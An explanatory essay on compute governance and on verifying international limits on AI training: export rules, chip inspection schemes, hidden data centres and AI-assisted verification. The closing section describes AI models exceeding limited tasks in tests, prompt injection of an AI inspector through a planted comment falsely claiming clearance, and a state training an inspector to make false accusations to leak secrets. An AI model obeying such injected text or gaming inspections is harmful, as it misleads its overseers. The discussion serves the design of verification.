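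Export law offered another route, but it covered goods and technology more clearly than services. According to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that export rules did not apply to selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In 2023 BIS banned exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China. That rule did not specify whether a chip rented to a Chinese company is "for" that company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

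Under the Remote Access Security Act, which was meant to settle the question, foreign entities would need a licence from BIS to use controlled items remotely, according to Bloomberg Government's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Export Controls* (2026). The House passed the bill by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, but it then went to a Senate committee and had not become law by November.

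BIS (2026) released an interim rule on 15 November to stop companies from getting around shipment limits by renting computing power in third countries. The rule took effect four days later and has two main parts.

The first part requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. The second part applies to data centres anywhere abroad, including those that American companies run. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including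 China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence to continue.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, they would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the limit applies to capacity rather than to the total size of a run, a company can't get around it by spreading a run over more time. Dividing the run between data centres is also harder, because officials add up the capacity of "linked" data centres that share work. A Chinese company that wanted 16,000 chips would need at least 22 unlinked data centres to stay under the limit at each.

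The rule also brings back know-your-customer checks, this time through the chip suppliers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects a supplier to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership, and to treat a refusal to give information as a warning sign. The law professor Liu Han-Wei says in CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* that "knowing your customer becomes a condition of access to the hardware". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a licence is also needed when someone else uses the computing power to train a model for a restricted company. A data centre may therefore have to ask about its customers' customers.

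These checks concern who benefits from the computing and reveal almost nothing about what the model might do. One exception covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops. A data centre can rely on this exception only if it knows what kind of work its customer is doing, which ownership records can't establish.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, although CNA reported that they had been legal until the new rule. Congress may resolve the dispute. Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had approved the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act for the defence bill, and that the AI Overwatch Act contained provisions to stop Chinese companies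 from using advanced chips remotely.

### Objections to reporting on customers

Commercial objections have been the most prominent. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied against the November rule and argued that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. Data-centre operators in Southeast Asia have a more immediate complaint about delays. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that he expected new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months, and that lenders would wait until they knew when the chips would arrive.

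Baker and colleagues reply that governments might allow more chip sales if they could verify how customers used the chips. Governments now block sales to whole countries because they can't tell harmless uses from dangerous ones. This is a good argument for better monitoring in the long run, and it should appeal to chip companies, but it gives little help to an operator who has to apply for a licence now.

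Another reply is that the burden would fall on very few companies. Heim and colleagues expected only a limited effect on competition because their proposal was aimed at jobs costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. The November limit is lower, since 750 chips would cost about $13 million a year at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low" and notes that an earlier rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

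Privacy is the main civil-liberties objection. Customer reporting makes private companies inform on their customers to the government, and a record of who trained what, and when, could expose a firm's research plans or a political group's projects. Heim and colleagues answer that providers would pass on only high-level information, most of which they already collect. A count of chip-hours, for example, does not include the content of anyone's messages. Baker and colleagues accept that monitoring could leak secrets and concentrate power. They would limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement.

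These limits are reasonable, but they conflict with the remedies for splitting. Lower thresholds and a central register of rentals would catch more evasion, but they would also give the government records on many more customers who had done nothing wrong.

Developers could also move to providers in countries with looser reporting rules. Heim and colleagues consider this problem decisive and write that their scheme depends on many governments adopting it. American rules have wide reach for now because most of the best chips use American technology, but a provider using chips made without it would not have that reason to report its customers.

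## Could states verify that nobody is breaking a limit on AI training?

American rules don't reach every cloud provider, so a worldwide limit on training would need an agreement between states. Each state would want evidence that the others were complying, because a state that held back alone could fall behind its rivals. In arms control, gathering and checking this evidence is called verification.

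The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries with nuclear power are not making weapons. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, just as the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. But enriching uranium leaves particles that an inspector can collect long afterwards by wiping a surface. A training run leaves the chips looking the same as before, and produces only a file that the owner can move or delete. Inspectors therefore need records that are made while the computation is running and that the owner can't alter later.

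### Snapshots and transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme for making such records, and later proposals have built on it. (Chinchilla is a language model.) The scheme assumes an owner who would like to cheat, but only if the cheating stays hidden. Refusing an inspection would count as a sign of guilt, as it does in a financial audit. The scheme works like this:

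1. At random moments, a chip's firmware briefly freezes it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner keeps the copy. The firmware computes a hash of it, a short code that would almost certainly be different if any number in the copy changed, and stores the hash where the owner can't rewrite it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. This contains the data in the order the model received it, the settings, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals.
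3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of all chips and their owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and read its hashes. The owner can send the chips to a neutral site to keep foreign inspectors out of the data centre.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and the transcript that led to them. Inspectors then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training, on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The transcript passes if the results are close to the weights the developer saved. They won't match exactly, because hardware introduces small random differences.
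5. Programs on the same cluster check whether the run obeyed the rules, for example by adding up its FLOP, and report only the answer.

The snapshot can identify the run because it contains millions of numbers that a different run would be extremely unlikely to reproduce. The inspectors never see the data or the model.

### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Suppose that 1% of a country's chips were used in a forbidden training run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that none of them was used in the run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was. This is true whether the country has 100,000 chips or 10 million.

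However, the share of chips used to break the limit may be much smaller than 1%. In a stock of 10 million chips, 1% is 100,000, and a cheater may need only a tenth as many. The same 300 checks would then have a 26% chance of detecting the violation, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%.

For a check to detect a violation, a chip used to break the limit must also contain a snapshot. In Shavit's main example, each chip saves one every ten days on average, so the chance that it has saved at least one over 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%. This lowers the success rate of the 300 checks only slightly, to 94%. More frequent snapshots would raise the rate, but each one may delay every other chip working on the same run.

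A snapshot taken before a training run reaches the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped in time. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. Inspectors could compensate by setting their own threshold at half the legal limit. A cheater could try using fewer chips for longer, but each chip would then be inspected more times, and Shavit calculates that this tactic raises the chance of escape by less than 5%.

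For a worldwide system, Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP. To have a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days after it ended, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 a year, the system would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

That number is encouragingly small, but it depends heavily on the limit, because random sampling catches enormous training runs well and small ones very poorly. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require ten times as many checks and about 2,300 inspectors. At 10²² FLOP, one of these chips could complete a forbidden run in 39 days, so inspectors would have to check nearly every chip in the world every month.

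### Forged transcripts

The main unsolved problem is that a developer might forge a transcript. The rerunning test comes from research on proving who trained a model, and other researchers have made fake transcripts that pass the original version. The cheating developer Shavit considers is harder to catch than the model thief the test was designed for, because the developer knows the true history of the run and might spend more than the training cost to hide it.

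There are some defences against cheating. States could require developers to generate a model's starting weights from a short, known code, so that nobody could pass off one long run as several short ones. They could also require developers to store a hash of their data and settings before training, when nobody yet knows what weights will result. And inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. But developers rely on reinforcement learning much more now than they did in 2023, and its data is hard to fix in advance because the model generates much of it during training.

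Chips used for work other than training are also a problem. A chip running a climate simulation has no model weights to record, and Shavit knew of no simple way for the firmware to distinguish such work from training. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt, and states could verify compliance only for the rest.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must establish that the jobs an owner declared happened as described, that those jobs followed the rules, that the owner's known chips ran no other large jobs, and that no large cluster is hidden elsewhere. A cheater needs to evade only one of these checks and will choose the easiest. If inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting cheating on the first three but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, a sensible cheater would build the cluster and face a 30% risk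 of being caught.

Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence, which they call "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. Security features inside the chips would give the most direct evidence. A chip could sign a certificate that it had trained a particular model with particular code and data, and software for this already exists in a limited form. But these features may not withstand an attack by a state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security device. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the technologies that it and AMD use to protect data during processing. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw once a chip is made, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

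Network taps avoid some of this difficulty because they sit outside the chips. They record a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and inspectors look for traffic that doesn't match any declared job. Some flexHEG designs would work this way. States could fit taps to existing equipment and keep them simple enough for both sides to examine. The strongest taps would have to monitor every exchange between chips, which would require redesigning some of the most advanced networking hardware. Owners would also worry about spying, so they would want to take some of the taps apart and keep the rest off the internet.

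Another layer uses sensors that measure power draw, temperature or electromagnetic signals. If a data centre's declared jobs should have drawn 8 megawatts but the meters recorded 10, inspectors would want to know what used the other two. Sensors can't establish what a declared job was, so inspectors would combine them with partial reruns like Shavit's. Sensors are also imprecise, and a small violation could fall within the margin of error. Like the network taps, they still need research, and covering every chip could take millions of them.

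The other three layers rely on people. Under a whistleblower programme, staff would meet inspectors regularly, see some of what their employer had declared, and perhaps receive a reward for reporting a lie. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%, by the same arithmetic as for the chips. A state could reduce this to 26% by using only 30 people, and further by choosing loyal staff and watching them. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people.

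Inspectors could also interview staff who don't want to reveal anything, and compare their accounts. Conspirators can rehearse a story, though a large group may struggle to keep it consistent. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

Finally, national intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without the other side's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from such agencies. A small country might be unable to check a larger one's claims, but under an agreement between the United States and China, it could expect each to watch the other closely.

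States could use the people-based layers almost immediately, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that such a government could evade the technical layers until research improves them. They did find a plausible answer to every form of evasion they identified in these layers, but their working paper had not been peer reviewed, and many of the devices don't exist yet. Funding has been small, with $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms announced in 2025.

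### Accounting for every chip-hour

Inspectors still have to use this evidence to judge whether a particular data centre is breaking the limit. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI describe a process of elimination. Inspectors would first locate the AI chips and exclude hardware of little use for a large training run, such as most gaming cards. They could also exclude chips that were switched off, or in small groups with outside connections too slow for training.

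The operator would have to keep a register of the jobs run on the remaining chips, and inspectors would rerun parts of some jobs in a trusted data centre to check that the register is accurate. The operator would then try to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s. In 30 days they provide 300,000 chip-days of computing, and inspectors can account for 285,000 of them. An H100 can perform about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day at full speed, so the other 15,000 chip-days could have supplied up to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This 5% gap is large enough to hide a violation of a 10²⁴ FLOP limit at a single site. Hiding a violation of a 10²⁵ FLOP limit would take the same gap at eight such data centres.

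Rerunning jobs requires access to a developer's code and weights, which Scher and Thiergart think governments may one day guard as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. Even a trusted data centre might leak them. Watching chips from outside is less intrusive but easier to deceive. If disguising its training made it only 20% slower, that would hardly deter a state prepared to spend billions on cheating. Scher and Thiergart want safeguards that would make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long.

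They are still hopeful, because physical access can often replace missing technology. If governments admitted inspectors, the inspectors could be counting chips within a year and jointly guarding the doors of data centres within two, while secure location checks built into chips are at least two years away. So the speed of verification depends mostly on politics, at least at first.

### Finding hidden data centres

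Even careful inspection of known chips can't reveal a training run on chips that inspectors don't know about. Inspectors could also look for the data centres. Large ones use a lot of power, and satellite images can show their construction and sometimes their cooling equipment. This might work for a site with 100,000 chips. But developers are getting better at linking distant sites, and a state could divide the same chips among 20 sites of 5,000 to make them harder to find.

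Each of these sites would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres already have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, and most computing in data centres has nothing to do with AI. Satellite pictures are unlikely to show which kind of chip a data centre contains. A state could also use power from outside the public grid. The United States Navy, for instance, has at least 100 reactors that can each generate tens of megawatts or more. Dividing a run among many sites might raise its cost, but even a 30% increase would not stop a government that badly wanted the result.

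Power use will also become a weaker clue as chips get more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.6-fold yearly improvement in computing per watt. At that rate, a cluster of a given capacity would need half as much power after about a year and a half.

They therefore recommend tracking the chips instead of looking for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could watch the production lines and record every new chip in a directory. Shavit adds a chain of custody, in which each company that receives chips, or the wafers they are cut from, is responsible for any that go missing before the next company receives them. The directory would also record resales and breakages, and random inspections would check its accuracy. A secret factory would be hard to equip because few companies make the necessary machines.

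Chips that companies have already sold are the biggest gap in verification. There are millions of them, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they are. Governments could make owners declare their chips and compare the declarations with sales records and intelligence, but would probably still miss some chips.

How much this matters again depends on the limit. At 40% of full speed, 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days while drawing little more than one megawatt. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023. If inspectors lost track of one in every 4,000 chips from a year of similar shipments, the missing chips would be enough to reach that limit. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would leave more room for error, because the same chips would need almost ten months to reach it.

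Other evidence could fill part of the gap. Inspectors could check a data centre's design for hidden rooms during construction, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants. They could also ask suppliers of specialised cooling and electrical equipment where it went. Hiding a site also creates more potential witnesses. Satellites couldn't see a data centre under the sea, for example, but few companies know how to build one, and someone who worked on it might talk. If a state used many small sites, searches for suspicious buildings would become less effective, but whistleblowers and custody records would remain useful.

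### A draft treaty and its penalties

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets much lower limits than most of these methods could enforce precisely. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would also ban post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP. This rule is for models created before the treaty took effect. Many of these models will already have public weights, so nobody can stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent large changes to them.

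Authorities would monitor training runs starting at 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about a week. This would help the treaty's technical body follow trends in AI and adjust the limits. The draft would also restrict research into better training algorithms, because they reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. This restriction would be particularly hard to verify by counting chips.

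Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for jobs that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for 60 days at 40% of full speed would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the draft's limit. The treaty would therefore have to rely more on tracking nearly all chips and keeping them in monitored places. A low limit is still useful if some violations go undetected, because a cheater who stays small enough to avoid being caught will probably end up with a weaker model than a developer who can openly train up to a high limit.

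Detection also has to lead to a response. The IAEA refers serious cases to other governments, mainly through the United Nations Security Council, and leaves any punishment to them. According to Baker and colleagues, other states could respond to a violation of an AI agreement by resuming their own training, imposing sanctions, cutting off chip exports, withdrawing security guarantees, or launching cyberattacks or military strikes on the project. All of these would also hurt the states that used them, so the hope is that the threat alone would deter violations.

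Much of the evidence would be ambiguous, and a government that treated every discrepancy as a violation could start a crisis over a faulty meter. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating the site, and demanding a temporary shutdown only if doubts remain. It might also be unclear whether a company had acted alone or with its government's help. One way to judge this is to require governments to report violations on their own territory, so that a government would be suspected if it failed to report something it should have noticed.

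These steps take time, and the model may be finished before they are complete. Anyone can copy its weights once training is over, and Shavit's 30-day detection period starts only when the run ends. To stop a run before it reaches the limit, inspectors would have to sample chips continuously and raise the alarm while the run is still well below the limit, which would mean more inspections and more false alarms.

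### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Diplomacy is at a much earlier stage than the draft treaty. President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would hold a dialogue, with a meeting by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

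ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the slightly different versions that the two governments published. The White House refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" as a general term for AI, so the American name is less dramatic than it sounds. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing said it respected the American wording. Both versions describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, without mentioning a limit on training.

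In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that this work had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. Sharing testing methods could help, but it gives the other side much less access than letting it test a model or inspect a data centre.

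The incident channel may be useful for verification. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the governments would likely use it if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Each government would first need rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on which incidents to share. They would probably also need technical staff to run the channel. A treaty on training would need similar reporting rules and staff, as well as evidence that did not depend on each government's honesty.

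Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the United States and China can currently achieve. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept a halt. He still expects the talks to help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

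A serious accident could change this quickly. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as evidence that a severe threat can make rival powers cooperate. After a comparable AI crisis, governments might want inspections within months, but secure chips, network taps and trusted data centres would take years to build if nobody had started beforehand.

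## Which parts of monitoring and verification could AI do?

In the MIRI working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects a treaty between rival states to involve screening millions of computing jobs a day, even if inspectors look at only a small random sample. People can't read that much, so the proposals give some of the work to AI.

| Task | What the AI would receive | What it would produce |
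|---|---|---|
| Checking chips and firmware | Design files, code and a list of requirements | Suspected flaws, or a proof that the design meets the requirements |
| Reading logs and training code | Job records, code and data-centre measurements | A list of suspicious jobs, with the evidence for each |
| Confidential inspection | A developer's secret code, data or model | "Compliant" or "not compliant" |
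| Finding undeclared data centres | Satellite images, power use and trade records | A ranked list of sites and shipments to investigate |

### Checking chip designs and firmware

Anyone relying on a licence meter or a flexHEG's guarantee processor would want to know that it had no hidden flaw. A mathematical proof can cover every case, whereas ordinary testing tries only some and can miss a flaw that an attacker later finds.

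*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes "provably compliant hardware" on this basis. Such a chip would run a program only if it came with a proof that it obeyed the agreed rules. People would decide on the rules, with AI helping to make them complete. AI would then write the program and search for the proof, and a simple checker would check each step of the proof before the chip ran the program.

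Finding a proof takes far more work than checking one. The proofs for the seL4 operating system, for example, took people an enormous effort. It doesn't matter who or what wrote a proof, because even an AI trained by a hostile state can't get a false proof past a sound checker, and each government could write its own checker. This makes proof-writing the safest of these tasks to give to a powerful AI.

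Suppose states want an AI to prove that Petrie's licence meter works. The rule might be that once the meter reaches zero, the chip does nothing until it receives a valid licence with a higher number than the last. If the AI makes a mistake in the proof, the checker rejects it. But if the people who wrote the rule forgot to say that only the regulator's signature makes a licence valid, the checker could accept a correct proof about a useless meter, and the mistake might go unnoticed until someone forged a licence. A proof that assumed the chip always carried out its instructions correctly would also fail to rule out the voltage attack described earlier.

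Tegmark and Omohundro supported their optimism with progress in automated theorem-proving. An OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in one library in 2020, and a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022. Even with better theorem-proving, a state that has a proof about a chip's design still has to establish that the factory built that design. In 2025 Baker and colleagues listed checking a scan of a finished chip against its design files as an open problem. Cankaya treats any chip that a state did not make itself as untrusted, even after inspection.

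Proofs are therefore most promising for small devices that each side can build for itself. Cankaya cites a prototype "sentry" that checks another processor's work before releasing the results and needs only 3,543 lines of hardware code. Tegmark and Omohundro also want proofs that entire AI systems are safe, but they doubt that neural networks could ever be proven safe, because their inner workings are too messy. To prevent a forbidden training run, it would be enough to prove that the meter counts correctly and that nobody can reset it.

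### Reading logs and training code

Ordinary programs can do some of this work. For example, if a treaty includes a list of approved models, a program can check whether a model's hash is on the list without any judgment. AI would be useful where someone has to judge what a computing job was for, such as whether a supposed software test was part of a larger training run.

Early versions of AI monitoring tools already exist. Cankaya describes an inspector that Hausenloy and Li built from Anthropic's model Claude. It reads a record of a chip's power use, memory, temperature and other measurements, then returns a verdict, a confidence level and the signals behind the verdict. In a demonstration, it distinguished training from inference and classified models by size. Anthropic's Clio system analyses how customers use Claude and gives staff only general summaries. Clio has detected coordinated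 misuse, but Anthropic has chosen not to connect it to automatic enforcement.

Ansari reports that simpler classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But that result comes from cooperative settings. No one has yet shown that these classifiers work when someone tries to disguise the activity, and Cankaya says the same of AI inspectors.

Someone trying to cheat could also target the AI inspector through prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in the material a language model reads so that the model obeys it. For example, they might add a comment to the training code saying that another inspector had already cleared the file. A person would probably find that suspicious, but a model might accept it.

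Inspectors can catch an AI's false alarms by checking its evidence, so an AI that cites particular log entries is much more useful than one that only gives a score. Missed violations are harder to find because the AI flags nothing for inspectors to check. Inspectors could estimate how many it misses by secretly planting known violations in the records, but this would work only if the planted violations resembled what a real cheater would do.

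### Five violations among 10,000 jobs

In the earlier example of a cloud provider's classifier, false alarms far outnumbered real violations, and the imbalance grows as violations become rarer. If only five of 10,000 declared jobs break the rules, an AI inspector with the same error rates as that classifier (99% detection and 1% false alarms) would flag about 100 compliant jobs along with the five violations, so only about one flag in 21 would be right. With 95% detection and 5% false alarms, it would flag about 500 compliant jobs, and only about one flag in 106 would be right. Ansari knows of no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone, and without one, this calculation can't be done with real figures for that method.

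People would therefore still have to investigate, but AI would save them a lot of work. If each investigation took two people one week, the 105 flags would occupy about five people for a year, while investigating all 10,000 jobs would take about 450. A second check on the flagged jobs, with the same error rates and independent mistakes, would leave only about one compliant job to investigate. As with Drexler's monitors, a copy of the same model would add little, so the second check should be of a different kind, such as rerunning part of the job.

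The harder problem is interpreting a flag when the governments involved are rivals. Cankaya notes that a mismatch in the records could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that changed one digit. If inspectors get used to faults, a cheat can blame a mismatch on one. A reader of the online version of *A System Overview* expected AI inspectors to raise so many false alarms that a cheat could persuade the other side to disregard them.

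Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical and, much as Baker and colleagues suggest, agreeing on a step-by-step investigation that ends in a clear finding. If the owner also logs the type of chip, the weights, the software versions and a few other details, inspectors may be able to reproduce a model's calculations digit for digit. The owner could then no longer use small differences as an excuse. Cankaya has shown this for a small model while it was running, but not for a large training run.

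### A confidential inspector

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. Human inspectors could read a rival's code instead, but they would remember the rival's secrets. An AI could read everything, give a one-word answer and then lose its memory of what it had read.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work. Both sides agree on a model, the exact question, what the model may read and which answers it may give. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data insecurely. The model reads the company's code and database, but the system around it releases only "yes" or "no". The model must keep no information between inspections, and both sides need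 a way to confirm that the agreed model and question are being used.

Cryptographic methods can keep data secret with much stronger guarantees, but they are very slow for this kind of work. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite a system that takes about five minutes to produce each word or word fragment with a 7-billion-weight model. They instead built a working version of Shumailov and colleagues' idea on chips sealed by confidential computing.

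Duddu and He's tests show why the sealed chip isn't enough. In one, a model held a private document and other parties asked questions about it. When the questions were designed to extract secrets, two of the three models revealed a secret in every answer, and the third in 57% of answers. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such attacks and added a second model that rewrote any answer containing a secret. The leak rate fell to between 0% and 5%, with little loss of accuracy on the original task. Checking an answer took about 9 seconds, compared with 2 or 3 seconds to produce it.

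These results are encouraging for short documents and small models, but one of the measurements may be too favourable. Duddu and He used the same type of model to remove secrets and to judge whether any paraphrased secrets remained, so the two might have had the same blind spots. They also assumed that every party trusts the chip's manufacturer and did not consider attacks that read secrets from a chip's timing or power use, and neither simplification would suit the United States and China.

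A treaty inspector would leak less because it gives shorter answers. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, whatever the question. Cankaya describes another system, Agentic Witnessing, which answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Four possible answers can carry two bits, but the small extra leak may be worthwhile because an inspector that can't say it is unsure has to guess.

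Accuracy is a bigger concern. Shumailov and colleagues asked a 2024 model to check solutions to a standard puzzle, which is to give each point in a network one of three colours so that no two connected points match. The model was right only 35% of the time and recognised just 14% of the correct solutions. An inspector that made errors at that rate would wrongly accuse most of the parties that had complied. Current models are much stronger, so the result mainly shows why accuracy should be measured before anyone relies on a model's verdict. The same model did better when asked to write a program to check the solutions. Similarly, an AI could write an inspection program for both sides to read and approve, and the program could then give the verdict.

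*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a prototype that combines programs and AI in this way. The two sides draft and sign a plan containing the code, the questions and the permitted answers. They then send their encrypted data to a sealed computer that can run only the signed plan. If it wrongly reports a violation, the accused company can submit further evidence, which the AI also considers inside the sealed computer. The post claims this can settle practically any dispute, since an innocent company will have evidence to clear itself. That is too optimistic for a treaty, because the evidence might be a military secret or might no longer exist. A cheat could also use appeals to learn which changes get past the inspection, so the post proposes a public record of every failed attempt.

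A false "compliant" verdict would be much harder to notice. The box can check only what it is given, so even if it works reliably, a company might pass by submitting clean code while running something else. The hashes and network taps described earlier are meant to prevent this by tying the submitted records to the real job.

Erasing the inspector afterwards is also harder than it sounds. In 2025 Shumailov and colleagues wrote that leading AI chips had no built-in way to guarantee that they kept no data, so operators would have to isolate them and switch them off and on again. Cankaya describes a more convincing test, in which inspectors fill a machine's entire memory with random data and then demand randomly chosen pieces of it at short notice. A machine that had secretly kept old data would not have room for all the new data. The test would take tens of minutes for the working memory of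 a group of servers, and hours for their disks.

### Searching for undeclared data centres

AI might also compare satellite images with lists of declared sites, and match chip sales against import records and purchases of cooling equipment. Ansari reports that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, but this finding is about the camera and doesn't establish that AI could reliably search a whole country. Baker and colleagues count satellite images among the less robust sources, useful only as a supplement to their six layers.

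False alarms are a greater problem here because very few buildings hide AI data centres. Suppose a country has 50,000 large industrial buildings and two of them hide AI data centres. A search of satellite images that wrongly flags 1% of buildings would produce 500 false leads. If a separate search of trade records also wrongly flagged 1%, and the errors were independent, both searches would wrongly flag only about five of the same buildings. But following up only the buildings flagged by both would miss a hidden site if either search failed to flag it.

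Inspectors would discover a false lead by visiting the site, if the country let them, but a site that the AI missed would stay hidden until someone learned of it from a whistleblower, an intelligence agency or a missing shipment. AI is therefore better suited to deciding where people should look first than to certifying that a country has no hidden sites.

### Would the AI need open-ended goals?

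All this work can be divided into tasks with a clear end. An AI can search for a proof for a fixed number of hours, read one set of logs or rank one batch of images, and then stop. None of it requires an agent that pursues a goal in the world for months.

A careless instruction could still create an unbounded agent. An AI told to "make sure that nobody is hiding a data centre" would have no clear point at which to stop, since more surveillance could always add a little certainty. If it were instead told to "rank these 50,000 buildings by how closely they resemble a data centre", its task would be complete once it produced the list, and officials would decide whether to collect more data.

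An AI told to do a limited task may still go beyond it, as some general-purpose models have done in tests. The confidential inspector is also restricted by its surroundings. It works in a sealed room with no network connection, can send out only a word, and loses its memory afterwards, so it has few ways to act on any other goal. People can check these limits more easily than they can check the AI's motives. An AI that searched trade databases over the internet would have none of these protections unless its designers added them.

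### Who would trust the other side's inspector?

States in arms-control agreements have usually sent their own inspectors. Uppsala University's *Who Watches* examines 99 methods of checking compliance in 31 agreements. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. Agreements among three or more parties used other inspectors in almost half of cases, either from a body the treaty set up or from an existing organisation.

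An agreement between the United States and China could follow the same pattern, with each side bringing an AI it had trained. The inspecting state would trust its own model's verdicts. The inspected state would not need to trust the model's judgement as long as it could appeal, but it would have to be sure that the model wasn't being used to spy on it. Cankaya's design therefore uses at least three separate computers inside the inspected data centre, one trusted by the inspecting state, one by the inspected state and one by a third party. All of them receive the same data, and an answer leaves the room only if they agree on it. Inspectors have used a simpler version with nuclear warheads, where a sealed device analyses radiation readings and reports only a pass or a fail.

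A commenter on the auditor-in-a-box post describes how even a one-bit answer could leak a secret. A state could train its inspector to make a false accusation if, and only if, the rival was using a certain new training method. The appeal would clear the rival, but the state would have learned that the rival was using the method. The commenter thinks a few leaked bits might be acceptable, while Cankaya warns that even a handful could matter. That depends on what the bits reveal, since a few digits of a model's weights would be worthless, but knowing that a rival has adopted a particular method could redirect a whole research programme. The commenter suggests using five models from five countries and releasing only the majority's answer, so that three would have to collude to leak anything.

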